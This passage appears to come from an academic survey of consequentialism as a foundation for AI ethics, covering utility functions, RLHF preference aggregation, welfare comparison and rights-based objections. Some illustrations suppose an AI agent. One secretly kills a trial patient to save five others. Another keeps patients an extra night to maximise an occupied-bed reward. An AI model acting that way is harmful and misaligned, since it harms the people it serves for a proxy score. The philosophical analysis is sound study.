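Hibbard's argument avoids the problem of specifying welfare, because it starts from what an agent needs in order to choose at all. He describes the agent's possible futures as histories, each of which is a sequence of its actions and observations. The argument is:

- An agent that can always make a choice needs preferences between histories that are complete (for any two histories, it prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C).
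- A utility function, which gives each history a number, can express any such preferences.
- An ethical AI system should therefore have a utility function to maximise.

The second premise is true for a short list of histories because we can rank them from worst to best and number them in order, giving ties the same number. Hibbard points out that it also holds for some infinite lists. If the preferences are incomplete, the agent may have no way to decide between two actions. If they are circular, with K worse than L, L worse than M and M worse than K, no history is best.

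Hibbard presents this as a case for "utilitarian ethics", but a rule against lying fits the same form. In the earlier hospital case, the agent could get ventilators for four patients by filing a false report. Its designers could use either of these functions:

Utilitarian: u(h) = lives saved

Rule against lying: u(h) = lives saved − 10 × lies the agent tells

| History | Utilitarian | Rule against lying |
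|---|---|---|
| Agent is honest, four patients saved | 4 | 4 |
| Agent is honest, nobody saved | 0 | 0 |
| Agent lies, four patients saved | 4 | −6 |
| Agent lies, nobody saved | 0 | −10 |

If honesty would save nobody and a lie would certainly save all four patients, the utilitarian agent lies (4 is more than 0) and the other agent tells the truth (0 is more than −6). Both maximise a utility function. Hibbard accepts this, and suggests that designers could write rules into the function by making it account for how many the agent breaks and how serious they are. His argument therefore supports using a utility function to express an ethics, but doesn't establish which ethics it should express.

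A consequentialist might reply that the rule against lying is consequentialist, since the consequences of an act are usually defined to include the act itself. But suppose one lie by the agent would stop five other agents from lying, and no lives are at stake. If the function deducted 10 for anyone's lie, lying would score −10 and refusing −50, so the agent should lie. The function above deducts only for the agent's own lies, so refusing scores 0 and lying still scores −10. This special concern with one's own conduct is typical of deontology, and if it counts as consequentialist, the word excludes very little.

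Risk makes the translation harder. Suppose the agent can accept a task that will probably save four patients, but has a probability p of ending with the agent telling a lie and saving nobody. The expected utility under the rule against lying is:

4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 4 − 14p

This is above zero whenever p is less than 2/7, so the agent would accept a risk of up to about 29 per cent. A moderate deontologist might agree. A strict deontologist, who would not accept any risk of lying no matter how many people could be saved, could not express their view with any finite penalty.

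A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends utility functions to choices under risk. It assumes continuity: given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good one is exactly as desirable as the middling one. A strict deontologist rejects this assumption when the bad outcome is a lie. So maximising expected utility is not completely neutral between moral theories, though it can accommodate many theories besides utilitarianism.

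Someone could also reject Hibbard's requirement of completeness, because some goods may not be comparable. He replies that societies already decide how much to spend on people's health care and education, and that if people do not tell powerful AI systems how to rank outcomes, some non-human process will determine the ranking. This is a fair warning about systems that act without supervision, but a system with gaps in its ranking could still avoid any option clearly worse than another and refer the remaining choices to a person.

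### What AI research already assumes

Another way to defend a consequentialist foundation is to argue that the field already has one:

- Researchers and regulators aim for AI that is beneficial, which is a matter of its consequences.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, trains agents to maximise value.
- AI research therefore already relies on consequentialism, and its ethics should do so openly.

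Some evidence supports the first premise. Catapang calls the harm-reduction frameworks common in AI ethics inherently consequentialist, because they try to predict and reduce harms such as misinformation. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that consequentialism and utilitarianism have thrived in machine learning, and cites Franzke's claim that utilitarian values pervade AI governance.

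Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, defends both premises. She argues that the phrase "beneficial AI" implies a commitment to consequentialism, and that reinforcement learning brings in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism", which judges each act separately by how much pleasure and pain it produces. But she presents this as a warning, because she thinks researchers have adopted a moral theory without noticing and that its well-known faults will appear in their machines. She suggests they consider limits on maximising, such as a fairness constraint or a way for an agent to recognise that it has had enough reward.

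Her claim about "beneficial AI" is too strong. Almost every moral theory gives some weight to good results, and beneficence is one of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. A surgeon can want her operations to benefit her patients and still refuse to operate on anyone who has not consented. She would be a consequentialist only if she thought that consequences alone determined whether an operation was right.

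Her claim about reinforcement learning depends on what such an agent maximises. The standard quantity is the expected discounted return:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward the agent receives now, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, and E stands for expected value. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns to act in ways that maximise V, and this does resemble the utilitarian aim of maximising expected welfare.

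But the rewards can measure anything. Hibbard describes a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward, and nobody's welfare depended on the score. Even where welfare is at stake, the reward can differ from it. Suppose a hospital rewards an agent for every occupied bed. The agent fills 80 beds if it sends patients home as soon as they recover, and 95 if it keeps them an extra night. It will learn to keep them, although they would rather go home and other patients are waiting.

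Another difference is that the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after 25 steps is worth 10 × 0.9²⁵, or about 0.72, so the agent prefers a reward of 1 now. If the rewards stood for people's welfare, the agent would choose a small benefit for someone today over one ten times as large for someone later. Most utilitarians would reject this choice, since they do not think a person's welfare matters less merely because it comes later.

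The comparison with pleasure does not help either. If the reward were the agent's own pleasure, an agent that maximised it would be an egoist, whereas a utilitarian tries to maximise everyone's welfare, including that of people whose happiness brings her no pleasure.

Roff anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in mathematics and ethics. She replies that the mathematical concept descends from Bentham's and has kept its content. She may be right about the history, but the content has changed. As the rule against lying shows, a mathematical utility function can represent preferences that Bentham would have rejected. Roff also concedes that a reinforcement learning agent lacks the moral feelings and natural sociability that utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill relied on to make people care about others.

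Only a claim about structure remains. An agent that maximises a single total will sacrifice anything its designers left out of it, and critics have long accused utilitarianism of sacrificing rights in the same way. This similarity is a good reason for engineers to read the philosophical literature, as Roff recommends, but it does not support a consequentialist foundation. Even if the whole field relied on consequentialism, that would not show that it should.

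### Programs as patients and as agents

The argument from scope is that utilitarianism can cover a program's own interests, which critics say the technical and sociological approaches leave out. If a program can fare well or badly, a utilitarian has to count its welfare, and doesn't need a separate theory of robot rights to do so.

Della Foresta and Hibbard both treat the program as an agent that makes choices. Consequentialism can also determine what an agent ought to have done. On this view, an OpenAI agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face should also have warned someone if the expected benefit of preventing the attack was greater than the expected harm of a false alarm.

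What consequentialism implies about whether programs are responsible for what they do is less clear. In the essay for Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld compares a sufficiently powerful AI system to a thunderstorm to argue that only the results of a machine's behaviour matter. People do not care whether a storm has good intentions or follows rules, as long as it does not harm them. But nobody holds a thunderstorm responsible either, so if the comparison is accurate, a program can cause enormous harm without deserving blame.

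Hibbard holds designers responsible for what a utility-maximising system does. He argues that the system's only intention, if it has one, is to maximise the function its designers gave it, and that if it has none, any intention behind its actions is theirs. Like Deborah Johnson's account of computer systems, this argument is harder to apply to OpenAI's agents, because the company's intentions do not explain everything the agents did.

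A consequentialist could blame a being only when doing so has good effects. Blaming a person may change her behaviour or discourage others from acting as she did. Retraining or deleting a program would probably work better than blaming it. On this account, the difference between a program and a person is which response works, and some people will think this leaves out what it means to deserve blame.

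The omission may not matter much at present. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that any existing machine is a moral agent responsible for its actions, and warns against concluding that machines need their own ethics just because their behaviour matters morally. But consequentialists have a reason to study a program's aims even if nobody can blame it for them, because those aims are evidence of what it will do next.

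## Turning consequentialism into an algorithm

Before a consequentialist machine can rank outcomes and choose the best, its designers have to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it, how to combine different individuals' welfare, how far into the future to look and how to forecast the results of each act. Della Foresta's claim that the machine only has to rank and choose leaves out these decisions, which are most of the work.

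### A program that does the sum

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a simple early program that applies Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic utilitarianism. The user enters each possible act and the name of everyone it would affect. For each person, the user chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and one of three likelihoods, which are very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) and not very likely (0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each act and recommends the act with the highest total.

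A fuller version of the algorithm also includes how long the pleasure lasts:

total net pleasure = sum, over everyone affected, of (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose act A has a 0.5 probability of giving one person strong pleasure (2) for three days, and a 0.9 probability of giving each of two others mild displeasure (−1) for a day. Act B has a 0.9 probability of giving each of the three people mild pleasure (1) for a day.

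A: (2 × 3 × 0.5) + 2 × (−1 × 1 × 0.9) = 3 − 1.8 = 1.2

B: 3 × (1 × 1 × 0.9) = 2.7

B is better on these figures. But if the probability that the first person enjoys A is 0.9, A scores 5.4 − 1.8 = 3.6 and is better than B. The recommendation changes at a probability of 0.75, and few people could tell whether somebody's chance of enjoying something is 0.7 or 0.8.

Duration can also change the result, but JEREMY has no term for it. Even if the first person is very likely to enjoy A, the act scores (2 × 0.8) − 2 × (1 × 0.8) = 0 on JEREMY's scale, while B scores 2.4. Multiplying the first person's pleasure by three days would raise A's score to 3.2, above B's. The levels of pleasure are coarse too. A user might describe both a good holiday and recovery from a serious illness as "very pleasurable", and JEREMY would treat them as equal.

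Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person could, given the same data. But JEREMY's user supplies all the data, including the list of possible acts and the people affected, and the program only does arithmetic that anyone could do with pencil and paper. Although it adds up the numbers impartially, a user who favours her friends can still exaggerate their pleasures when she fills in the form.

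The researchers moved on from JEREMY for a different reason. They thought its theory conflicted with moral intuition, because it could permit killing one person to save five. Their next program, MEDETHEX, advises health workers whose patient has refused treatment. It scores each option on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy, and learns from cases on which ethicists agree how to rank the options.

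In one of these cases, a patient has long-standing religious reasons for refusing an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Under the scoring rules, accepting his decision would score −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties, and trying again to persuade him would score +2, +2 and −1. A simple sum would favour persuasion by 3 to −2, but the ethicists thought the health worker should accept his decision. MEDETHEX needed only four such cases to learn a principle that covered all 18 possible cases, but the ranking of the duties came from the ethicists' intuitions.

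### Who counts, and for how long

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) use consequentialism to criticise the usual fairness metrics. Even the metrics that measure outcomes, and so may look consequentialist, consider only the people the program makes decisions about, the immediate results, and one property of those results, such as calibration. A bank could meet such a standard while lending to people whom the debt will ruin.

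To see how much depends on these limits, suppose a bank is choosing between two lending rules with the following effects on total welfare:

| | Applicants now | Neighbours now | Applicants' children in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous rule | +30 | −25 | +60 |

If only the applicants count, the generous rule is better by 30 to 20. If their neighbours count as well, perhaps because easier credit pushes up rents, the strict rule is better by 20 to 5. Including the children makes the generous rule better again, by 65 to 20. But if the bank discounts future welfare by 10 per cent a year, the children's 60 is worth 60 × 0.9²⁰, or about 7.3, and the strict rule is better by 20 to 12.3.

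Card and Smith doubt that there is a good moral reason to discount future outcomes, but add that discounting is hard to avoid in practice because forecasts become less accurate further into the future. If ten different things could happen at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences after ten steps.

Uncertainty is a poor reason for a fixed discount rate, though. Some distant effects, such as the danger from radioactive waste, are easy to predict, while some of next week's effects are hard to predict. A designer worried about bad forecasts could lower the probabilities of uncertain effects without discounting their value.

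### Forecasts and experiments

JEREMY relies on its user's forecasts, but a robot that acts alone has to make its own. *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) describes a robot by Vanderelst and Winfield that simulates the consequences of each possible act and scores them with a utilitarian calculation based on Asimov's laws. A more complex simulation makes the predicted consequences more realistic, but it doesn't correct a designer's mistake in assigning values to them.

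Ramanayake and colleagues also gave people a dilemma in which the forecast matters a great deal. A rule reserves Covid-19 vaccines for people at high risk, but giving a few doses to celebrities might persuade many others to get vaccinated. Suppose a dose reduces the chance of dying by 2 percentage points for a high-risk person and by 0.01 points for each person a celebrity persuades. Ignoring the benefit to the celebrity, giving them the dose saves more lives if they persuade more than 200 people. A health worker would have very little idea whether a celebrity would persuade that many. Neither utilitarian nor deontological ethics fully explained the participants' choices.

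Experiments can improve forecasts. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it never learns whether it was right to reject the others. It could lend to 200 randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject. If nearly all of them repay, the bank can change its rule and thousands of later applicants will benefit. If 40 per cent default, the experiment has left 80 people with debts they cannot pay.

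Card and Smith think that randomised trials are justified in medicine, where people agree about the aims, results usually apply to other patients, and there are established safeguards. They are much more sceptical about experiments on complex social problems, which rarely meet these conditions. A consequentialist can include the value of an experiment's findings in the calculation, but must then also forecast how useful those findings will be.

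Randomisation can also be fair, because it gives everyone an equal chance. A utilitarian has no reason to value an equal chance for its own sake. If two patients would benefit equally from the last ventilator, tossing a coin has the same expected welfare as giving it to the one whose name comes first in the alphabet.

### Finding preferences in a physical world

All of these methods assume that somebody has already identified the beings whose welfare counts. Oesterheld tries to avoid this assumption in his formal version of preference utilitarianism, which starts from a world where nothing has a label such as "person" or "agent" and works out what each part of it wants.

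He uses a cellular automaton as a simple model of physics. It consists of cells, each in one of a limited number of states, and a fixed rule that determines all the states at the next moment. A structure is a pattern on some finite group of cells. If the real world worked like this, a person would be one very complicated structure, and a stone would be another.

To decide what a structure s wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to maximise a utility function u, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable that explanation is:

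P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is the prior probability of the goal, which is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent with that goal would choose this structure, and P(s) is the overall probability of the structure.

Take a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees. Imagine that there are 1,000 possible structures of its size, of which ten do this equally well. Someone who wanted a steady temperature would choose one of the ten, so P(s | u) is 0.1. Someone with no goal might choose any of the 1,000, so the probability of this one is 0.001. If the prior probabilities of the two explanations are 0.2 and 0.8, the probability that the thermostat's goal is a steady temperature is:

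(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96

If 500 of the 1,000 structures kept the room at 20 degrees, P(s | u) would be only 0.002 and the answer would fall to about 0.33. The method therefore avoids treating every effect of an object as a preference. Entropy increases around almost everything, so an increase in entropy is very weak evidence that an object prefers it.

The welfare of a structure is then the value of the world's whole history h according to each possible utility function, weighted by the probability that the structure has that function. Total welfare is the sum over all structures at all times:

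W(h) = sum over times, structures and utility functions of P(u | s) × u(h)

This is a precise answer to who counts, but it may be wrong. Oesterheld wants people's preferences to count for more than those of simple objects, but the formula doesn't ensure that a person's goals get more weight than the thermostat's 0.96. He acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The sum also includes every finite group of cells, so a woman and the same woman without one of her hairs are separate structures, and it is unclear how many times she counts.

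Nobody can run the calculation to check how serious these problems are. The prior that Oesterheld suggests depends on the shortest description of each goal, and no program can find that description for every goal. P(s | u) depends on what a rational agent would choose, which decision theorists still dispute. In the real world, the calculation would also need complete information about every particle.

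Even with all this information, the total could be infinite if the world never ends. Oesterheld suggests comparing histories term by term. If two endless histories differ only in that one contains an extra happy person, the difference between them is positive, even though both totals are infinite. In other cases the result can depend on the order in which one adds the terms.

Oesterheld later adapted the method to happiness in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018). In that paper, an agent's welfare depends on how far it believes its preferences are satisfied, which he tries to infer from the information stored in its physical state. In his example, Anna's main aim in life is to protect the environment, and her memories are full of evidence that it is in a bad state. On this theory she is unhappy, even if the evidence is misleading and the environment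 is thriving. Preference utilitarianism would count her as well off in that case.

A difficulty is that people do not believe everything they have evidence for. Oesterheld imagines Bob, who could work out from the information he has that his chance of dying in a car crash next year is 0.01 per cent. Bob thinks he is an unusually good driver and puts it at 0.0001 per cent, so the formula would underestimate his happiness.

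### Learning from people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training language models, avoids the need to infer preferences from particles. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict people's choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

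If 60 per cent of people choose A, its score will be about 0.41 higher than B's. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The data record which answer each person prefers but not how strongly, so a higher score doesn't always mean higher total or average welfare. Suppose that 60 people each gain 1 unit of welfare from A rather than B, and 40 people each lose 5. Total welfare is 200 − 60 = 140 units higher with B. But if everyone always chooses the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

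Researchers measure this kind of loss as "distortion", which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility. If answer A gives the 60 people 1 unit each, answer B gives the 40 people 5 units each, and neither gives the others anything, the averages are 0.6 and 2. A model that always gives answer A has a distortion of 2/0.6, or about 3.3.

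People do not choose so consistently in practice. This helps the reward model, because people who care little choose the answer that is worse for them more often, which gives some information about how much they care. If each person follows the formula above, with their own welfare in place of the scores, people who gain 1 from A choose it 73 per cent of the time, and people who lose 5 choose it less than 1 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins only 44 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model correctly favours B.

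However, the correction is only partial. If the 60 people gain 2 units each instead of 1, they choose A 88 per cent of the time, and A wins 53 per cent of all comparisons. The reward model now scores A higher, although B is still better by 80 units in total. Someone who would lose 50 units under A chooses B hardly more often than someone who would lose 5, because both choose it almost every time.

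People reveal even less when their choices are more consistent. In the original example, if everyone's choices were three times as sensitive to differences in welfare, A would win 57 per cent of the comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that when each person makes only one comparison, every method of learning from the data has a distortion of at least about η/2 in some cases, where η, assumed to be large, measures how sharply choices respond to utility. With η = 20, even the best method could sometimes achieve only a tenth of the possible average utility.

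An answer's score also depends on which other answers people compare it with. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a reward model is trained on comparisons made by people with different preferences, it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer beats the alternatives on average. Suppose that 60 people prefer A to B and B to C, and 40 prefer B to C and C to A. With only A and B in the data, A wins by 60 to 40. If the developers add C and test every pair equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, which averages 70 per cent. B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

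Collecting more of the same data might not solve the problem. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), RLHF ends at a point where the welfare effects of giving slightly more weight to each source of training data average out to zero. The weights maximize total welfare only if each of these effects is zero. If more weight for one group's comparisons would raise welfare by 3 units and more weight for another's would lower it by 3, the average is zero, but developers could still raise welfare by shifting weight from the second group to the first.

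A chatbot can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a guarantee about a population's average welfare may not hold for particular groups, but that systems with user accounts can adapt to each user. In the example, giving A to the 60 people and B to the 40 would produce 60 + 200 = 260 units, more than giving everyone the same answer. This works for advice about what to cook for dinner, but not for allocating a hospital's ventilators, because a ventilator given to one patient is unavailable to another.

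### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The claim that B is better by 140 units assumes that a unit is worth the same to each person, which even perfect information about everybody's choices would not establish. As with Ana and Ben, rescaling one person's numbers can change which option has the higher total. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can currently measure welfare well enough to compare it fairly between people, because people differ in temperament and in how they report their feelings. Two people who are equally well off may rate their welfare as 8 and 5 out of 10.

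This is the most serious obstacle to a utilitarian algorithm, since better forecasts and faster computers would not remove it. The economist John Harsanyi seemed to offer a way round it in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses his theorem to justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF. The theorem has these assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
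- Society's preferences satisfy them too, and treat everyone symmetrically.
- If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that society must then rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. This is a strong argument for adding utilities rather than, say, multiplying them, though not everyone will accept the assumption about society. If someone thinks it is fairer to toss a coin between two equally needy patients for the last ventilator than simply to give it to one of them, their preferences violate the axioms.

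The theorem also does not fix the size of one person's unit of utility relative to another's. If Ana is indifferent between a middling outcome and an even chance of her best or worst outcome, the middling one is halfway up her scale. But this does not determine how long her scale is compared with Ben's. Requiring the sum to treat people symmetrically makes sense only if their utilities are already in comparable units. RLHF provides even less information about utilities, because people usually compare definite answers rather than gambles.

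A designer could instead set everyone's scale to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, a method Oesterheld mentions. If A and B are the only outcomes, the 60 people who prefer A get 1 from it and the other 40 get 1 from B, so A wins 60 to 40 and the method is no different from a vote. It works better if the scale covers everything that could happen in a life. A mild preference between two answers is then a tiny fraction of the scale, and relief from severe pain is a large one.

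This still assumes that the best and worst possible lives are equally good and bad for everyone, which may be false if some people feel everything more intensely. Oesterheld hopes that determining everyone's utility function by the same fair method might make the result morally acceptable. Perhaps it would, but the justification would then be that everyone gets an equal say, which differs from the utilitarian one that equal amounts of welfare get equal weight.

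Other systems openly use voting instead of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Yu and colleagues describe one that learned models of individual voters from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and combined those models to reach a collective decision. With voting, however, a large majority with a trivial preference can outvote a minority with a great deal to lose.

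The best reply for utilitarians is that rough comparisons are often good enough. Human bodies and behaviour are similar enough for people to be confident that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mild itch is for another, even though nobody can state the exact ratio. In the example of the 60 and the 40, B is better as long as a unit for someone in the smaller group is worth more than 60/200 = 0.3 of a unit for someone in the larger group. Somebody may doubt that the units are exactly equal but still be sure that they differ by no more than a factor of three.

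That reply does not help when the totals are close, or when the individuals are too different for people to compare even roughly. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes will be acceptable to everyone, and that choosing one is a political act. An algorithm could at least show how far its recommendation depends on that choice. In the example, it could report that B is better for any weight above 0.3, and leave the decision to the people affected if they cannot agree whether the true weight exceeds 0.3.

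## Objections to a consequentialist foundation, and the rival foundations

Even if engineers solved these measurement problems, so that an algorithm could add up everyone's welfare correctly, many philosophers would still refuse to follow its recommendations. Some object that a higher total can be unjust to the people made worse off to achieve it. Others think that the things people value do not all fit on one scale, or that how people reach a decision matters as well as the result.

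### Sacrificing one person for others

Imagine that a hospital's AI agent also runs clinical trials. It could secretly give one patient a drug that will kill her, and the results would save five later patients. This would save a net four lives, so a utilitarian who looks only at this act should want the agent to do it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued against this reasoning that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person balancing her own gains and losses. Someone who has a tooth pulled sensibly accepts pain now for comfort later, because she gets both. But the patient who dies in the trial gets nothing in return, and nobody experiences the net gain of four lives. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons, and many use it to defend individual rights.

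Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes a similar objection to preference utilitarianism. If Roman spectators enjoy watching lions kill Christians, the enjoyment of a large enough crowd will outweigh the victims' wish to live. If three victims each lose 10,000 units of satisfaction and each spectator gains one, the show increases total satisfaction once the crowd exceeds 30,000. A utilitarian could refuse to count cruel preferences, but this would not help in the drug trial, where the five patients only want to live.

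Many consequentialists reply by judging rules instead of single acts. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Suppose a rule allowed secret lethal trials, and the trials saved 40 more people a year than they killed, but the rule made 10,000 people too frightened to go to hospital and 1 per cent of them died as a result. Those 100 deaths would outweigh the 40 lives saved, so the best rules forbid such trials. R. M. Hare's two-level theory has similar results. Hare thought people should normally follow firm moral rules without calculating, and use utilitarian reasoning to choose the rules and to decide what to do when they conflict.

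This reply suits AI agents, since developers have to settle much of an agent's behaviour in advance and thousands of copies may behave alike. But it makes the patient's protection depend on how other people would react. Human doctors could hardly keep such a rule secret, because medical schools would have to teach it, whereas a company could put it into an agent with only a few engineers knowing. If the probability of a leak is p, the expected number of lives saved is 40 − 100p, which is positive if p is below 40 per cent. A rule consequentialist can insist that moral rules must be public, but then has to explain why publicity matters when secrecy would have better results.

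Critics also ask why someone who cares only about results should keep a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, answers that his theory does not depend on a general aim of maximising the good. He argues from reflective equilibrium that people should accept the theory because it fits and explains their considered moral judgements better than its rivals do. This avoids the difficulty, but it makes the judgement that the drug trial is wrong part of the evidence for the theory, so the theory cannot be the only reason for thinking that the trial is wrong.

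Utilitarians can reply that the five patients who will die without the drug are also separate people, and that nothing compensates them for dying. Someone who believes in rights has to explain why killing one person is worse than letting five die. Most people are confident that it is worse in this case, but less confident when killing one person would save five million.

### Preferences as a measure of value

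Tasioulas mainly criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in *Human Compatible* (2019) appears to treat the right act as whatever best fulfils human preferences. Tasioulas objects that this view reduces ethics to prediction and optimisation, and thinks it appeals to AI researchers because it resembles their own work. He thinks governments do something similar when they use wealth as a stand-in for satisfied preferences and neglect goods that markets supply badly, such as access to justice.

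Tasioulas objects that people's preferences can be prejudiced, rest on false information or be adaptations to oppression. Suppose a firm never promotes women, and after ten years a clerk there has stopped wanting promotion. A system that maximised the satisfaction of her preferences would have nothing to correct. In his view, ethics includes thinking about what people *should* prefer, so existing preferences cannot be the final standard.

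Preference utilitarians can reply that the preferences that count are those a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. If a patient refuses a drug because she wrongly believes it is poisonous, her informed preference may be to take it. Tasioulas believes his objections are fatal, but he has not shown this, because he mentions such "patched-up" theories without examining them.

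Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) provide the missing argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They note that economists already try to correct preferences, for example by ignoring choices that people make because of an addiction. But the idea of a preference doesn't determine which conditions distort it or how much information is enough. The clerk who no longer wants promotion and a nun who no longer wants money have both adapted to their circumstances. To correct the clerk's preference and leave the nun's alone, a designer needs a view about which circumstances are oppressive, and perhaps about what makes a life go well.

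That is a good reason not to base ethics entirely on preferences. It does not refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist can hold that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good whether or not anyone prefers them. G. E. Moore was a consequentialist who counted beauty and personal affection among the greatest goods. On such a theory, the clerk is missing something valuable even if she does not want it.

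### Preferences in AI alignment

The same doubts affect AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify four assumptions that are common in this field:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
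- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four. They object to the first partly because behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she probably prefers apples. But her purchases fit equally well with a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. They even fit with her trying to satisfy her preferences as little as possible. A program that learns from behaviour therefore needs assumptions about how people think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would let the program recognise some choices as mistakes.

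A record of preferences also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose two people prefer answer A to answer B, one because A is more honest and the other because it is more polite. Their recorded preferences are identical, and don't show whether a chatbot should choose a rude truth or a polite lie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate concepts such as honesty and kindness, then weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, likewise want "thick" models of value that record what a value means and why people hold it. They concede that this work is still mostly theoretical.

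In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 to find out how alignment researchers understand values. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described "values", 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values a system should follow.

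These figures probably exaggerate how far preferences dominate the field. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, and considered only papers that cited those four. The readers who classified the papers also disagreed a good deal. The text gives their average agreement as around 85 per cent, but the figures in the table average about 70. Agreement was about 85 per cent on the use of preferences and of utility maximisation, but only 54 per cent on whether a paper treated value as one thing or many.

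Smart and colleagues go too far when they conclude that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences is committed to a set of beliefs about human values, including that they are individual, static and reducible to a single value. A teacher can give an essay a single mark without believing that only one thing makes essays good, and an engineer can use a reward score in the same way. But the engineer may forget what the score leaves out, which is more likely if nobody has defined the values it is meant to represent.

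### Values without a common scale

Consequentialists who accept several goods still have to compare them, which Tasioulas thinks is sometimes impossible. Someone choosing a career may have good reason to prefer teaching to surgery, yet there may be no single best profession for her, only several that are no worse than one another. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who must either stay in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

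A person who cannot say whether staying or leaving is better is not necessarily indifferent between them. If she were, a small bonus for staying, such as £100, should make her prefer to stay. If she still cannot decide, she did not consider the original options equally good, and a utility function cannot represent her preferences. Because she prefers neither original option, the function would need u(stay) = u(leave). Since u(stay with £100) is greater than u(stay), it would also be greater than u(leave), which would mean that she prefers to stay with the bonus.

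A range of weights can represent them. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, and leaving scores 2 and 8. If w is the weight of freedom and 1 − w the weight of security, the totals are:

Stay: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

Leave: 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

Staying is better if w is more than 5/11, or about 0.45. If she regards every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as reasonable, neither option is better overall. Raising the security of staying from 3 to 3.5 lowers the threshold only to about 0.43, so neither option is better overall even then. But she can rule out a third country that scores 2 for both, because staying is better at every weight in the range.

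A consequentialist can accept all this and require only that people never choose an option when a better one is available. The economist Amartya Sen defended this weaker idea of maximising, which does not need a single best option. So incommensurability is an objection to theories that give every outcome one number, such as standard utilitarianism, but not to consequentialism in general. Accepting incommensurable goods does, however, weaken one argument for a consequentialist foundation, which was that it could settle conflicts that a list of principles leaves open. A consequentialist who accepts such goods has to leave some of those conflicts open too.

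In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can reduce unwanted variation between judges. Tasioulas objects that the book treats a bail decision as a prediction of whether the defendant will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also consider the seriousness of the charge and the effect on the defendant's children. Two judges who weigh these differently may both be reasonable, so some of the "noise" may be acceptable disagreement. But a defendant may then be jailed only because she got the stricter judge. Tasioulas recognises this difficulty, since courts should also treat like cases alike, and does not claim that there is one right balance.

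### How people reach a decision

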